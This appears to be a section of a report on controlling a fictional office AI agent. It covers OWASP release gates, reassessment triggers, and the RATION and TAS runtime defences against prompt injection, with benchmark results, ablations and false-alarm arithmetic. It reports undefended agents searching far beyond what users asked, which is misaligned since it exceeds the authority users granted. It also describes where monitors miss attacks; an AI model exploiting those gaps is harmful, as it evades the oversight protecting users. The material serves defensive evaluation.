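The office agent's severity score of 8.1 and expected loss of $14,600 a year are useful only if they could change what the company does. Managers could use them before release to decide whether the agent may start work, or software could use them during a task to decide whether to allow the agent's next action.

### Release gates

AIVSS, the scoring system behind the 8.1, comes with a procedure for approving releases. OWASP recommends a governance board of senior staff, including the heads of security, law and privacy. The board decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows, where they may run, and which safeguards each level of risk requires. A committee of specialists classifies each agent as high, moderate or low risk before deployment and after major changes. The classification determines how deeply the organisation reviews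 the agent, whether it needs extra attack tests or human approval steps, and whether the board or a release committee must approve its release.

OWASP sets no score at which an agent becomes high risk. The committee combines the scores with "qualitative judgment", so two committees could classify the same score of 8.1 differently. The procedure would also work with verbal ratings, so numerical scores are helpful but not necessary.

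A company can add its own numerical threshold, but it also has to decide how much testing to pay for, because a strict threshold with a small test rejects many agents that the company would want. Suppose the fictional company will release a new version of the office agent only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2% of injections succeed. (All figures about the company are again invented.) The smallest test that could show this is 150 independent injections with no successes. An agent with a true rate of 1% meets the threshold but would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 1,000 injections and up to 12 successes allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 2% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

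### When to reassess

OWASP recommends a new assessment after any change that may alter the risk. Its examples include new agents, tools, models, memory stores and outside connections, as well as newly observed attacks and new regulatory guidance. A company should add wider permissions, which OWASP's examples don't include, because raising an agent's payment limit can increase the possible loss even if the agent gets no new tools. OWASP also recommends scheduled reviews, such as quarterly or annual ones.

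The company doesn't always have to repeat the whole assessment. For the office agent, it could start with the estimate that each event makes doubtful:

| Event | Estimate in doubt | First thing to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Attack success rate | Attack tests |
| The agent gets a calendar tool | List of attack paths | Component map and attack trees |
| The agent gets access to more contracts | Cost of a theft | Loss estimate |
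| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | Attack success rate | Tests that include the new attack |
| Three months pass without a known change | Number of malicious emails | Count of confirmed attempts |

OWASP also wants reassessments to cover combinations of parts, so after adding the calendar, the company should check what the agent can do with the calendar and the contracts together.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Perplexity and two American universities, compares undefended agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4. With the newer model, the attack success rate fell from 62.5% to 0.2% on AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank and travel tests described earlier. It fell only from 46.8% to 43.2% on Agent Security Bench (ASB), and rose slightly, from 50.8% to 53.3%, on a set of travel tasks from a third benchmark. A company that repeated only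 the AgentDojo test would have thought that the new model had almost solved the problem.

### Measuring risk during a task

A release decision covers all of an agent's future tasks. Du and colleagues instead want software to quantify the risk of each action, add it up as the agent works, and compare the total with a threshold for the task. They trace this idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Organisations seldom adopted it for human users, but agents act much faster than people and aren't deterred by punishment.

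RATION keeps three separate totals: tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). It sorts past tasks into categories and sets a threshold for each total at the 95th percentile of attack-free runs in that category. It doesn't estimate the probability or cost of harm.

When a user makes a request, a language model picks the matching category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a recipient, a maximum payment or a number of emails. Ordinary software then checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break a stated limit or use a tool that never appeared in past tasks in that category. If a call would take a total over its threshold, the software holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. The agent may then propose the same call again, so the thresholds don't impose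 a fixed maximum.

If the office agent's future work resembled its past work, about 5% of ordinary tasks would exceed each threshold. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% of tasks would exceed at least one, or 10 to 30 of the 200 emails it handles each day. The totals are also only a rough guide to harm, because an email with a stolen contract attached adds one call, the same as a harmless reply.

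Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. One of them, DTap, covers 14 kinds of work and uses attacks developed by an automated attacker. Another, AgentDyn, has open-ended tasks that force the agent to change its plans. They compared RATION with 13 other defences, two of which, Tool Filter and Progent, resemble fixed permissions. Tool Filter chooses a set of tools before the agent reads any outside content, and Progent enforces rules about tools and the details of each call. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

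| Benchmark | No defence | RATION | Tool Filter | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 16.5% / 80.4% | 11.2% / 29.0% | 31.1% / 77.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 68.3% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 6.7% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.0% / 83.6% | 3.4% / 34.5% | 7.1% / 80.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 0.0% / 80.0% | 9.5% / 56.8% | 0.7% / 81.0% |

RATION stopped most attacks and only slightly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. The largest drop was five percentage points on AgentDyn, where the margin of error is about 12 points. RATION also used about a third more tokens than the undefended agent on DTap's telecom tasks. Tool Filter was safer on DTap and AgentDyn, but it prevented the agent from completing any AgentDyn tasks.

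On ASB, however, Progent did about as well as RATION. A language model wrote Progent's rules for each task, so the results don't show how well permissions would work if an administrator who knew the job had written them. The tests used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other benchmarks, partly because almost no attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn succeeded against GPT-5.4, which left little for a defence to prevent.

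### What the measured totals added

To find out which parts of RATION mattered, Du and colleagues switched them on one at a time:

| Controls in use | Attack success, DTap telecom tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| User's limits on totals as well | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of usual tools as well | 6.4% | 5.9% |
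| Thresholds from past runs as well | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Limits from the user's request account for about three-quarters of the improvement on the telecom tasks and 85% on AgentDyn. Setting a limit of three emails doesn't require a risk estimate, though the software has to count emails to enforce it. The thresholds from past runs, which come closest to a risk estimate, made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped some of the remaining attacks, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70% to 63.3%. Moving the thresholds from the 80th percentile to the highest value in past runs changed the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point on either benchmark. In these tests, most of the protection didn't require measuring accumulated activity, though doing so sometimes helped.

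The totals may matter more when there is no attacker. Du and colleagues gave agents tasks in which a web page was missing or a site refused further requests. Undefended agents searched well beyond what the user had asked for in 10 of 12 tasks with a missing page and 2 of 18 with refused requests, while agents using RATION did so in none. The researchers credit the accumulated totals, because each extra search can look reasonable by itself. But they didn't test the controls separately in these tasks, and zero failures in 12 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

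RATION also needs suitable past runs. In the tests, these came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which probably resemble the test tasks more closely than a company's old logs would resemble next month's work. Using artificial requests instead hardly changed the attack success rate, but the share of ASB tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80% to 48%. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Protecting a part of the agent's configuration that had been assumed trustworthy lowered it to 1.2%.

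### Scoring rare severe outcomes

RATION counts a harmless email and a disastrous one equally in its totals. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to account for severity in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. Their system, TAS, gives each step a score and limits each task's total score to 20.

TAS scores an action by combining points from fixed rules with a language model's rating. The rules assign 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points according to the action's risk level, then multiply the points by factors for what the action does, whether it reaches an outside party, and how much personal data it contains.

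The rules would give the office agent's simple file search 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. An ordinary reply to a supplier would get at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9 points if the tool were called "send_email", because "send" and "email" are both on the list of danger words. Attaching a contract full of personal data could raise this to about 97. The language model's rating may change these figures, but the rules alone put even the harmless reply well over the budget. They also score the theft at most 2.5 times as high as the reply, although the difference in harm is far greater. As with the numbered ratings in risk matrices, someone chose these points and factors without measuring losses.

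Before allowing an action, TAS generates 200 possible outputs for it and gives each a risk score. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving slightly more weight to the most severe. Suppose 192 of the outputs score 1 and eight score 60. The overall average is 3.4, which fits easily within the budget, but the average of the worst 11 is about 44, so TAS rejects the action. It then has the agent try something else, and ends the task with a safe response if several retries fail. When TAS allows an action, it subtracts the action's risk score from the budget for later actions.

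This method can detect uncommon outcomes but will often miss extremely rare ones. An outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance would be missing from 200 samples about 82% of the time. The samples also show only what the agent might produce, not what would happen afterwards, such as whether a customer would sue.

On AgentDojo, TAS reduced the attack success rate for a GPT-4o agent from 47.5% to 3.9% and raised its task completion rate from 56.7% to 63.3%. On ASB, attacks through outside data still succeeded 45.7% of the time with TAS, compared with 62% without a defence. TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation as the undefended agent.

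Pan and colleagues also tried a version that used the overall average instead of the worst outcomes. Attack success on ASB rose to 72.5%, which they take as evidence that the worst outcomes deserve special attention. But that is higher than the 62% for an agent with no defence. A safeguard that misses some rare outcomes shouldn't make an agent easier to attack than having no safeguard, so something else probably affected the result.

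The comparison with fixed permissions is also uncertain. Progent reduced attack success only from 47.5% to 46.5% in Pan and colleagues' AgentDojo test with GPT-4o, but from 62.5% to 7.1% in Du and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1. The models differed, and the permission rules may have too. TAS's result shows that scoring actions can help, but Progent's results vary too much between studies to show that scoring is necessary.

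### False alarms in ordinary work

For the same AgentDojo test, Pan and colleagues report that TAS wrongly flags 36.68% of harmless cases (the false positive rate) and misses 3.93% of risky ones (the false negative rate). If both rates held for 100,000 actions, of which 100 were risky, TAS would catch about 96 of the risky actions and raise about 36,600 false alarms. About one alarm in 380 would be real, and a person who spent a minute on each would need more than 600 hours to check them all.

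As with the email detector described earlier, the result depends heavily on how common risky actions are:

| Risky actions in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48,035 | 18,340 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 9,607 | 33,012 | 23% |
| 100 | 96 | 36,643 | 0.3% |

A benchmark includes many attacks to test defences, so its mix of cases differs from that of real traffic. If only 1 action in 1,000 were risky, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half the alarms to be real.

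However, the published rates are probably not true alarm rates. For every defence in the comparison, the false positive rate equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, and the false negative rate equals the attack success rate. The undefended agent has a false positive rate of 43.26%, even though it has no safeguard to raise an alarm. TAS may therefore wrongly stop far fewer than 36.68% of harmless actions. The calculation shows what such a rate would mean in practice, not how TAS would perform.

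The false negative rate might also be too optimistic if the tests gave TAS's language model the attacker's goal. The model's instructions have an optional field for this goal, which a company wouldn't know in advance. Filling it in would make attacks easier to recognise than they are in practice.

The company could measure its own false alarm rate by running the scorer on the office agent's ordinary work for a month without letting it block anything, then checking a random sample of the alarms. A month of real work might contain no attacks, so to estimate how many risky actions the scorer misses, the company would have to add known attacks to a copy of the system with dummy contracts.
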